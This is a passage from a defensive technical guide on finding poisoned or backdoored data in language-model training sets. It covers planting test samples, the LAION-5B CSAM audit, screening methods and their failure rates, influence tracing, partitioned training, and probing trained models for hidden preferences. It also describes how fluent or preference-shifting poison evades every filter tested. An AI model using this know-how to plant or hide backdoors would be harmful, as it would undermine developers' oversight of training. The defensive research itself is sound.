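5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer together.

The system searches 3.2 billion documents from pretraining, midtraining and later training. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. The index is stored on 40 terabytes of fast storage. When a language model graded the results for relevance from 0 to 3, the first document in each list averaged 1.82.

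Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer. A model may have learned a false claim from fifty pages but phrased it like a different page. Still, a red team that catches a model repeating a false claim could use the matches to decide which documents to read next. The method would probably help less with a backdoor that produces gibberish, because random output is unlikely to share long passages with any document.

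All exact searches fail when someone changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a true source ranked first, ½ for one ranked second, and so on. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on fragments of seven tokens, but trailed it by 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points on fragments longer than 15 tokens. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces, which many unrelated documents also contain. These were preliminary experiments on code, but translating or paraphrasing an article would break up matches in the same way.

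### Planting samples

When a search finds nothing, either the dataset is clean or the search is poor. To help tell which, the red team writes harmless documents that resemble the attack it has described, marks each one so it can find it again, and hides them in the data. It then counts how many of these planted samples the developer's checks catch.

If the checks find 180 of 200 planted samples, the estimated recall is 90%. Another 200 samples of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number, so the team should report an interval as well. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. For m planted samples, of which the checks found a share p, its ends are

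(p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 85% to 93%. The exact method that Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, use for their own tests gives almost the same answer, 85% to 94%. Had the team planted only 20 samples and the checks found 18, the estimate would still be 90%, but the Wilson interval would stretch from 70% to 97%, too wide to tell a good check from a mediocre one.

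The interval accounts only for random sampling error within the kinds of samples the team planted. Suppose the 200 samples include 50 of each of four kinds, and the checks find every sample of three kinds but only 30 of the fourth. Overall recall is 90%, yet an attacker who uses the fourth kind gets 40% of the samples through. The team should therefore report recall for each kind separately. Recall remains unknown for any kind the team did not plant. The people who built a detector are likely to think of the kinds it already catches, so someone else should write the samples.

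#### Where to put them

Inserting test samples into the raw crawl tests the whole pipeline, while inserting them just before the final check tests only that check. However, results from the whole pipeline are harder to interpret. If a team planted 200 documents in a crawl like Olmo's and only three survived, the filters might seem very effective at catching them, even though the pipeline discards ordinary documents at about the same rate. The team should therefore plant a second set of documents that match the first except for the suspicious feature, and compare how many of each survive. The team should also log where the pipeline removed each sample. A quality filter that drops a poisoned page for being badly written is some help, but it would miss a better-written page.

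The samples a red team plants to test the checks can themselves contaminate a dataset. Two hundred documents that share one unusual phrase are nearly as many as the 250 that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Someone independent of the checks has to keep a complete list of the planted samples and confirm that every one has been removed before training starts.

#### Testing filters for hazardous text

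The same test works for filters that remove dangerous knowledge, but planting dangerous text would create the problem the team wants to prevent. The team instead plants proxy knowledge, which is harmless text close to the dangerous subject. However, a perfectly precise filter should let harmless text through. One solution is to start with harmless documents that the filter already flags, such as a textbook chapter on how influenza spreads, and check whether it still flags them after changes that leave the content intact.

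The team might reword the chapter, translate it into another language, or print it and scan it badly so that text-recognition software misreads some letters. Since every version has the same content, any difference in recall comes from the change. An English word list will probably miss most of a Portuguese translation, and a bad scan can defeat a word list while leaving the text clear enough for a model to learn from. If a filter flags 95% of the originals but only 40% of the translations, its overall recall would hide the gap, especially if the test set was mostly English.

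The share of documents that a filter removes cannot replace this test. Meng and Zhang ran three word lists of increasing strictness over CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research papers, and the lists removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of the records. These percentages measure how much research each list would exclude, but even a list that removes 70% of the papers could miss the most hazardous one.

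In a separate test, Meng and Zhang used the same lists to block questions sent to a model. The middle list caught 18 of 30 harmful questions and wrongly blocked 2 of 30 safe ones, while the strictest list caught 22 and wrongly blocked 13. With so few questions, the gain of four is weak evidence that the strictest list would catch more elsewhere, but the rise in false alarms is too large to attribute to chance.

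### The audit of LAION-5B

The best-known audit of a training dataset looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images with their captions, published by the German non-profit LAION. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. To measure how much CSAM it contained, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory combined four methods in his report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), because each had a gap that another could partly fill.

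Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about how the work developed in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. An outsider had reported suspicious entries and got no response from those responsible. Thiel's group submitted a sample of them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image with known abuse images, and found no matches. A less persistent team might have stopped there. According to 404 Media, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, had already written that people had searched at length for such material and found none.

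The group then ranked the entries by the score LAION's own classifier had given each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel began with the highest scores. The order mattered because PhotoDNA by default accepted only about five requests a second, so checking the full dataset would have taken about 37 years. PhotoDNA uses perceptual fingerprints, which still match after small changes to an image. It fetched each image itself, so nobody at Stanford had to download or view one. The group passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to examine such images, and the centre removed false matches.

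Investigators then used each confirmed image to search for similar ones. LAION had published a numerical description of every image, and images with similar content have similar descriptions. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, a search from 27 matches produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, showing 43 different images. About one in 22 of the online candidates therefore matched, whereas LAION's later count implies about one link in 2.6 million across the whole dataset.

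The group also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list. In addition, the group compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Exact fingerprints stop matching if anything in the image changes, but comparing them is so fast that the group could do it on a very large scale.

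The auditors found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the auditors examined more than 32 million entries. A random sample of that size would have contained about six of the 1,008. The auditors found nearly all the others by ranking entries and following up on each match.

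Thiel wrote in his report that his total was a significant undercount, because the lists of known images are incomplete and about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked. The images behind those links may have been online when developers trained their models. In the interview, he guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

The audit had advantages that a search for poisoned documents lacks. Child-safety organisations had spent years collecting fingerprints of known images, and one of these organisations could authoritatively confirm a match. No comparable list of poisoned documents exists, and even experts may disagree about whether a biology paper is hazardous.

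### Repairing the dataset and testing again

LAION withdrew the dataset and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Carlini's team, by contrast, warned the maintainers of vulnerable datasets before publishing. A red team should agree at the start whom it will tell first and how much time it will allow for a response.

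Removing the links was harder than finding them, because anyone could compare the old version of the dataset with the new one, and the difference would be a directory of illegal images. Thiel concluded that the dataset needed a much more drastic change than removing a few thousand links. A public record of the papers a developer removed for biosecurity reasons would create a similar hazard.

LAION (2024) describes how, in August 2024, it checked its dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints of known images and links from child-safety organisations, as well as others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. It also removed roughly 65 million other entries that had a high unsafe score and suspicious words in their captions. The illegal links are now a tiny part of the difference between the versions, and people with old copies can clean them by deleting everything missing from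 the new one. LAION could do the matching without opening any links because it had computed a fingerprint of every image in 2023 to protect the dataset from poisoning, following the work of Carlini and colleagues.

LAION presents 2,236 as a strict upper bound on the number of links to known material, most of them probably dead, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. The bound is weaker than LAION suggests, because exact fingerprints miss any known image that someone has resized, except where Thiel's slower methods had already found the copy. The result also depended heavily on whose list LAION used. The 14 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre produced 1,129 matches, while the 2.2 million from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation produced 18, so LAION might have concluded that its dataset was almost clean if it had used only the British list.

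The new version relies on the unsafe score and the caption filter to catch images that are on no list. LAION set the score threshold at 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored higher, but Thiel had supplied fingerprints for 92 samples that scored lower. Thorn also warns that general filters for adult content can miss signs specific to child abuse. LAION could have measured how much its filter missed by hiding the fingerprints of some known images from the filter's designers and counting how many of those images the filter removed on its own.

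When a red team retests a repaired dataset, it should use new planted samples alongside the old ones. The old samples show whether the repair fixed the original failures, but only new ones can show whether the developer fitted the repair to those samples. The team should also check whether the repair caused more harmless data to be flagged, since a stricter threshold nearly always raises recall by flagging more of everything.

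Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and argued that most of the harm came from the models. When he gave the interview, days after publication, he knew of no platform that had removed any of them.

Large developers now scan for known abuse images before training. In 2025, two US senators introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act*, a bill that would have NIST write a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting such images. The legislation tracker congress.wiki lists no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced.

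A scan can find hazardous material without revealing where it came from, as happened at Amazon. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material In AI Training* reports that the company found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in its training data during 2025 and removed them before training. Amazon accounted for most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received that year. Some of the items were probably harmless, because Amazon prefers to over-report and accepts many false positives, according to its statement to reporters in NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The data came from outside sources, and Amazon said it had no details about the material's origin that could help investigators. NCMEC officials called such reports "inactionable". Without those details, Amazon can't easily exclude the same sources from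 its next collection, so it may have to find the same images again.

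## Screening data for poisoned samples

A screening program scores every sample in a dataset, and the developer removes or reviews the samples that score above a threshold. OWASP recommends anomaly detection for this but doesn't specify a method. The choice matters because a program will miss poison that lacks the feature it checks for, such as rare words or clumsy text. Two of the best-known methods date from 2018, when researchers tested them mainly on image classifiers.

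### Word counts and duplicates

The simplest detector computes how much more often each word occurs in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset, then flags samples containing the words with the highest ratios. An invented word used as a trigger should have a high ratio.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Phantom Transfer* on a public fine-tuning dataset with a trigger of that kind. The detector caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones. On another poisoned dataset, about Israeli dishes, it caught none of the poisoned samples, even though the team had tuned it to the attack.

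Pretraining data is probably harder to check this way. A web crawl is full of surnames, product codes and misspellings that each occur in a few hundred documents, so a trigger that occurs in 250 would not stand out. One refinement looks for words that nearly always occur with the same label, such as a strange word found only in film reviews marked negative. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that this method works only for text classification, because it needs labels.

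Duplicate checks won't catch an attacker who adds a short passage to many different pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments planted on web pages and ran the pages through filters from Olmo 3's pipeline. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The other filters let through 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. The filters removed most of the poison, but only because they remove most web pages of this kind.

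Graf and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite the text to make synthetic training data. Rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as strings meant to produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

### Perplexity

A perplexity filter runs each sample through a language model and flags text that the model predicts badly. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment ended in random tokens, so a filter like this would probably have caught them. It is much less likely to catch poisoned samples that read as fluent text.

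Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of poisoned and clean samples from three fine-tuning datasets. They set the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged at most 5% of the clean samples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned samples in one dataset and none in the other two, which is worse than flagging samples at random. The poisoned samples were more predictable than the clean ones. In a dataset of tweets, their median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for clean tweets. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for model-generated biased answers, which had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign answers.

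A developer could flag unusually low perplexity instead, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this might help. In their data, a randomly chosen poisoned tweet has lower perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. But the developer would have to know in advance whether poisoned samples have high or low perplexity, and plain, well-written text also has low perplexity. An attacker who knew both thresholds could try to write samples whose perplexity falls between them.

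OWASP also recommends monitoring the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training samples. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for two passes and ranked the samples by loss. The poisoned samples had lower loss than almost all the clean ones, presumably because a rule linking a trigger to one response is easy to learn. An alarm for high loss would therefore have missed them. An alarm for low loss looks promising on these datasets, in which 2% to 10% of the samples were poisoned, but the team did not test one.

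Another method, ONION, deletes individual words that make a text much less predictable. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other defences on four question-answering datasets. When the trigger was the writing style of a whole sentence, no single word revealed it, and the backdoor still worked more than 92% of the time on every dataset. ONION also damaged ordinary text. On one dataset, the model's accuracy on normal questions fell from 74.6% to 56.9%.

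### Clustering internal representations

Before a neural network produces an answer, it converts the input into a long list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to have similar representations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used this similarity to find poisoned samples that looked normal in the raw data.

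In one test by Chen's team, the training data for a traffic-sign classifier included pictures of stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limits. The trained network classified both these pictures and real speed-limit signs as speed limits, but it recognised the real signs by the features of a speed-limit sign and the poisoned ones by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The team expected this difference to appear in the network's representations.

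Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Run every training sample through the network and record its representation in the last hidden layer.
3. Take the samples with one label at a time, compress their representations to fewer dimensions, and divide them into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm, k-means, always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The team suggested comparing their sizes. Clean samples tended to split about evenly, while a label with 10% poison should produce one cluster with about 10% of the samples. A developer can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, and treat a score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 as a sign of poison. A slower test is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then run it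 on the removed samples. If they are poison, it should classify most of them as stop signs.

This worked well in the original experiments, where more than 99% of the poisoned samples landed in a different cluster from the clean ones. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the clusters don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as one changed pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing backdoor samples, so no threshold could have separated the two kinds of set.

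Most training text for language models has no labels, so a developer would have to cluster all of it together, and the two most obvious clusters might just be two topics or two languages. Zhao and colleagues tested CUBE, a clustering method adapted for text, on fine-tuning datasets in which 10% of the samples were poisoned. On one dataset, it caught every poisoned sample, but its scores imply that about two-thirds of the samples it flagged were clean.

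### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also worked with a trained network's representations, but gave each sample a score instead of dividing the samples into clusters. If a small group of samples shares a strong signal that the others lack, the representations will be unusually spread out in the direction of that signal. The score measures how far each sample lies from the average in the direction of greatest spread:

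score of sample i = ((rᵢ − mean) · v)²,

where rᵢ is the sample's representation, the mean is the average representation of all samples with the same label, and v is the direction of greatest variance, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product with v keeps only the part of the difference that lies along that direction.

Suppose five samples are each represented by two numbers. Four are clean, (1, 2), (1, 4), (3, 2) and (3, 4), and the fifth, (12, 3), is poisoned. Their mean is (4, 3), and subtracting it from each sample gives (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (8, 0). The first numbers vary much more than the second, so v is (1, 0). The scores are therefore the squares of the first numbers, which are 9, 9, 1 and 1 for the clean samples and 64 for the poisoned one.

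The method fails if the clean samples' own variation is greater than the variation the poison adds. If the poisoned sample stays at (12, 3) but the clean ones are (1, −7), (1, 13), (3, −7) and (3, 13), the mean is still (4, 3), but the second numbers now vary more than the first, so v is (0, 1). Each clean sample scores 100 and the poisoned one scores 0. This is one reason to handle each label separately, since pictures of birds differ less from each other than pictures from all the labels together.

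Tran's team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of one label's images. They then removed the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as they had added, and retrained the network. In more than half of the main runs, no poisoned images remained. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of images with the trigger, down from 74%. The developer has to guess the amount of poison in advance and always loses some good images. The method worked on representations from a trained network but not on raw pixels.

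The mathematics also suggests why the method may not carry over to pretraining data. Let ε be the poisoned share of the samples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean samples, and of the poisoned samples, in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages is at least

σ√(6/ε).

The guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 2,500σ when 250 of 260 million documents are. The method may still work at smaller distances, but its guarantee is of little use when the poisoned share is that low.

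Attacks on image datasets have also evaded spectral signatures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which category to check and let the detector flag 135 images, but it flagged none of the poisoned ones in most of the attacks they tried.

#### Results on language models

In 2026, Draganov and colleagues tested both 2018 methods on fine-tuning data that makes a model favour a particular person, country or religion. They trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the filtered data and asked it to name its favourites. When they instead removed a random 10% of the samples, the model named the four targets in 66%, 78%, 59% and 36% of its answers. After filtering with spectral signatures, it named them in 72%, 78%, 65% and 36%. Clustering did slightly better, with 56%, 64%, 49% and 30%.

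These results are poor, but the test was hard for methods of this kind. Every sample in the datasets was poisoned, so the detectors had no clean majority to compare the poison with. The team also took the representations from a general-purpose sentence model, whereas the original methods take them from the network trained on the suspect data, which should amplify a backdoor's signal.

Zhao and colleagues' GradSentry replaces the representation with a gradient, the change that training on one sample would make to the model's parameters. The program computes the gradient for part of the model's last layer and breaks it into 16 main directions with strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆. It then divides each strength by their sum to get shares pⱼ, and computes

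score = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16.

The score is near 0 if almost all the change lies in one direction and near 1 if the change is spread evenly across directions. The researchers found that poisoned samples score higher, and suggest this is because they have to teach the trigger as well as the normal task. Since the program scores each sample separately, it doesn't need a clean majority to form a cluster.

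When 10% of the samples were poisoned, GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in the main tests, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering. But on one dataset, its scores imply that only 54% to 58% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, so it also flagged about 9% of the clean ones. GraCeFul, a competing method that clusters gradients, flagged almost no clean samples on that dataset but missed about one in nine poisoned ones. The backdoors still failed completely after GraCeFul's filtering, so a filter can defeat an attack without removing every poisoned sample.

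GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine would need 60 to 150 days to screen 260 million samples, which is feasible for a large developer, though pretraining documents would probably take longer because they are longer than the questions and answers in these tests. A bigger obstacle is that the researchers tested GradSentry only on datasets with 1% to 90% of samples poisoned. A pretraining attack with 250 documents poisons a share about ten thousand times smaller than 1%.

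### Review by a language model

A language model can also read samples and judge whether they look suspicious. Draganov and colleagues gave a model 1,000 samples, asked it to identify suspicious themes, and then had it remove every sample in the dataset that matched them. On the dataset with the invented trigger word, it caught all the poison but also flagged 6% of the clean samples. Some of these mistakes were reasonable, because the dataset also contained harmful answers unrelated to the trigger. On an entirely clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of the samples.

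The model did better when the team described the attack to it. With a description, it caught all the poison in the dataset about Israeli dishes, which word counts had missed, and raised no false alarms. It was equally accurate on two reconstructed attacks that hid information in the choice of answers to harmless questions. Developers rarely have such a description, but they might get one after another company reports an attack, and could then search their own data for the same kind of poison.

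The review failed on data that makes a model favour a chosen target. The reviewing model flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples without a description of the attack, and at most 5.8% with one. A reviewer can only flag a sample if something in it looks wrong, and most of these samples look harmless when read one at a time.

Code training data is easier to review because other tools can examine what the code does. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) evaluates static analysis tools, which scan source code for known patterns of security flaws, alongside clustering and spectral signatures. Static analysis needs no trained model and can find a flaw whether an attacker or a careless programmer introduced it, but it only detects flaws that someone has written a rule for.

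### Tracing a behaviour to its samples

If a developer has seen a model misbehave, tracing can help find the training samples responsible. It takes an example of the bad output and ranks training samples by how much each contributed to it.

The best-known way to compute this is an influence function, which *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes as an estimate of how a model's output would change if a developer added or removed one training sample. The estimate avoids retraining the model for every sample. In its usual form, the influence of a sample x on some measured behaviour f is approximately

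−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the model predict x worse, so training on x moves them the opposite way. The gradient ∇f(θ) gives the direction that increases the behaviour. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss over the whole dataset, and adjusts for how tightly the other samples constrain each direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

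Results so far depend heavily on the method and the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. A method that combines gradients with the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision when given a prompt that triggered the backdoor. Methods based on gradients alone did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. IF-GUIDE, by contrast, cites earlier work in which influence functions did better than methods based on representations.

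*Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether high-scoring samples had the relevant property. For example, tracing a false claim about a medicine might turn up documents that share its question-and-answer format but do not mention the medicine. Deleting those documents would remove good data and leave the poisoned samples in place.

Tracing has found a real fault in data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) searched for unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 and found that certain distracting text could make the model comply with harmful requests. It traced this to contaminated preference data. Removing the identified samples reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Removing all data from the models that had produced those samples reduced it by 85%, which suggests that the sample-level search missed some problematic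 samples. People still had to decide which of the behaviours found were worrying, and the researchers tested the method only on OLMo models.

Tracing a backdoor is possible only after someone discovers the trigger or otherwise catches the model misbehaving. It can then explain the attack and help repair the dataset, but it can't replace a check before training.

### Working with mostly false alarms

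Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a dataset of 260 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will flag about 248 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones. Its precision is below 0.1%, and at a minute per document, one person working full time would need more than two years to read everything it flagged.

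A developer can make the list of flagged documents much shorter by using information about sources and by adding a second detector. In the table below, the second detector examines only the documents that the first one flagged, and has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. The suspect source has a million documents, including all the poisoned ones.

| What the developer screens | Good documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Precision |
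|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, one detector | 260,000 | 248 | 0.1% |
| Whole dataset, two detectors | 2,600 | 245 | 9% |
| Suspect source, one detector | 1,000 | 248 | 20% |
| Suspect source, two detectors | 10 | 245 | 96% |

One person could read the 2,845 documents in the second row in little more than a week. The calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag strange wording, the second will repeat most of the first one's false alarms, so it is better to follow a perplexity filter with a language model that evaluates meaning than with another perplexity filter. The second detector can also be slow and expensive, since it processes only a thousandth of the data.

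Reviewers may not have to read all 260,000 documents that the single detector flags. About one in 1,050 of them is poisoned, compared with one in a million in the full dataset. Someone reading the flagged documents in random order would have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one within about 3,150 documents, instead of 3.1 million without a detector. Starting with the highest scores, as Thiel did with LAION's images, should make this faster. If the poisoned documents share a phrase, an exact search can then find the rest.

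If the developer deleted every flagged document unread, only two or three poisoned ones would remain, far too few for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. But no detector described here has shown 99% recall with so few false alarms on pretraining data. At the 6% false positive rate of the language model used to find suspicious themes, the developer would delete more than 15 million good documents.

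*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that filters need near-perfect recall because attacks need so little poison. A weaker filter may be enough if the attacker can't easily supply extra documents. The backdoors in the paper used 0.1% of the training tokens, which is a large amount of text in a modern dataset, and survived later training on clean data. The paper also recommends preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, which would reduce an attacker's influence even when a detector misses the poison.

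### Limiting influence without finding the poison

Some defences limit how much any one sample can affect the final answer, without trying to identify which samples are poisoned. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies such methods as training-time defences and includes a 2021 method by Levine and Feizi among them. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) mentions approaches that divide a dataset and train several models in parallel.

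In the simplest version, a fixed rule assigns each sample to one of several partitions, using only the content of the sample. The developer trains a separate model on each partition, and the models vote on every answer. A poisoned sample can then affect only one model, and so only one vote. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, each changed vote can reduce the lead by at most two, so the answer is safe as long as the number of poisoned samples is less than

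(a − b)/2.

This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, which no detector can offer. But to guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the lead has to be more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models that all agree. If the dataset has 260 billion tokens, each model would train on about 520 million of them, far too few for a capable language model. Training might take no more computing power in total, since each model sees only its own share of the data, but every answer would require running all 501 models.

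The guarantee assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model, but Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their gibberish backdoor. With only five partitions, each model would receive about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents, and the backdoor would probably fail in all of them. The attacker would need roughly 1,250 documents to reach 250 in each partition. Five models need far less compute than 501, but each would still learn from only a fifth of the data, and answering would take five times as much compute as with one model of the same size.

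Voting also works better for classification than for writing. Models that label messages as spam or not spam can easily vote, but five models asked to write an essay will write five different essays. They could vote on each word as they write, which is slow, or on a narrower question, such as whether to comply with a request. Partitioning the training data might be reasonable for a small classifier in a hospital or a bank, but it is hard to justify for a general chatbot.

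Slightly different copies of a poisoned document weaken the protection because they can land in different partitions. The developer therefore has to remove near-copies before partitioning, or assign all documents from the same website to the same partition. The second option would limit an attacker who controls only one site to influencing a single vote, however many pages the site contains.

IF-GUIDE limits influence more selectively. It uses influence functions to find training samples that promote toxic output, and penalises their effect during training instead of deleting them. It does not require many models, but the developer must already know which behaviour to suppress.

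### Poison that passes every check

Draganov and colleagues (2026) report that poison survived all eleven data-level defences they tested. The success of their attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, which was not true of the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean samples. Mixing in clean data should therefore weaken the attack, and an outsider would find it hard to poison enough of a pretraining corpus, although a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset would not have this difficulty. The researchers thought the samples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

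One recommendation is that developers supplement data screening with provenance checks, audits of the trained model, and audits that examine a dataset as a whole instead of one sample at a time. A provenance check can raise doubts about a dataset from an unknown supplier even if every sample looks normal. An audit of the trained model tests for the unwanted behaviour directly, so it can succeed even when nobody can say which samples caused that behaviour.

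## Testing the trained model for poison the screening missed

A developer who can't find poison in a dataset can still look for its effects in the trained model. Training adds up faint signals from thousands of samples, so a model can learn a preference that no reader would notice in any one sample. The poison that Draganov and colleagues planted passed every filter, but its effect was plain in the favourites that the trained models named. It makes sense to try the data on a small model first, because a full-size model shows such a preference only after the developer has paid to train it.

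### Training a small model on the suspect data

In comparison training, the developer trains two copies of a small model, one on the suspect data and one on an equal amount of trusted data, and compares their answers to the same questions. The trusted data should resemble the suspect data in subject and style, or the models will differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much two models differ by chance.

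The suspect model and the clean models it is compared with also need matching training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's parameters with how it changed those of clean models. The test detected every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters). Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false alarms. On one model family, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the alarm threshold, which was based on a single clean model.

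A small model can be a good test for simple backdoors. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, even the smallest model learned the backdoor from 250 documents, though later than the others. According to Anthropic, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 75%.

But the small model has to train on enough of the poison. Suppose a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 250 poisoned documents. A model with 600 million parameters would normally train on about 12 billion tokens, and a random sample of that size would include only about 12 of the poisoned documents. Even 100 had no effect in the experiments. Training the small model on the whole dataset would take about a twentieth of the computing power that a 13-billion-parameter model needs, though nobody in that study trained a small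 model on so much data. Training it on all the text from one exposed source would take less computing power and keep that source's poisoned documents together.

Small models are a poor guide to complicated behaviour. If a model can't write a working program, testers can't tell whether it has learned to insert a subtle security flaw. Some effects also grow with model size. Draganov's team tried to make Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters favour each of 30 public figures, and the attack worked for more of the figures as the models got larger.

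The choice of model family can matter even more. When the team trained three other models to favour Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of its answers and Gemma-4-12B in 6%. When the target was Catholicism, Qwen3-14B named it in 12% and Gemma-4-12B in 38%. The clean versions of all three models never named either target. A developer should therefore test with a small model from the same family as the planned one, and treat a failure to find poison as only weak evidence that the data is safe.

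### Questioning the model

Comparison training produces two models, but testers still have to decide what to ask them. In automated interrogation, one model holds long conversations with the suspect model and another judges the transcripts. Petri is an open-source tool for this. Testers can also ask a short list of direct questions, such as what the model is loyal to. Both methods require only the ability to send messages. A third method is to write the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model complete the sentence. This requires control over the start of the answer, which the closed models in Draganov's tests did not allow.

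The team tried all three methods on four models that always favoured Reagan, and on four with a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. For the direct questions and set openings, GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong with the model. The table gives the share of audits in which it flagged the model. The last row shows false alarms on a clean model.

| Model | No trigger: direct questions | No trigger: set openings | Trigger: direct questions | Trigger: set openings |
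|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | not possible | 20% | not possible |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | not possible | 10% | not possible |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma 3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

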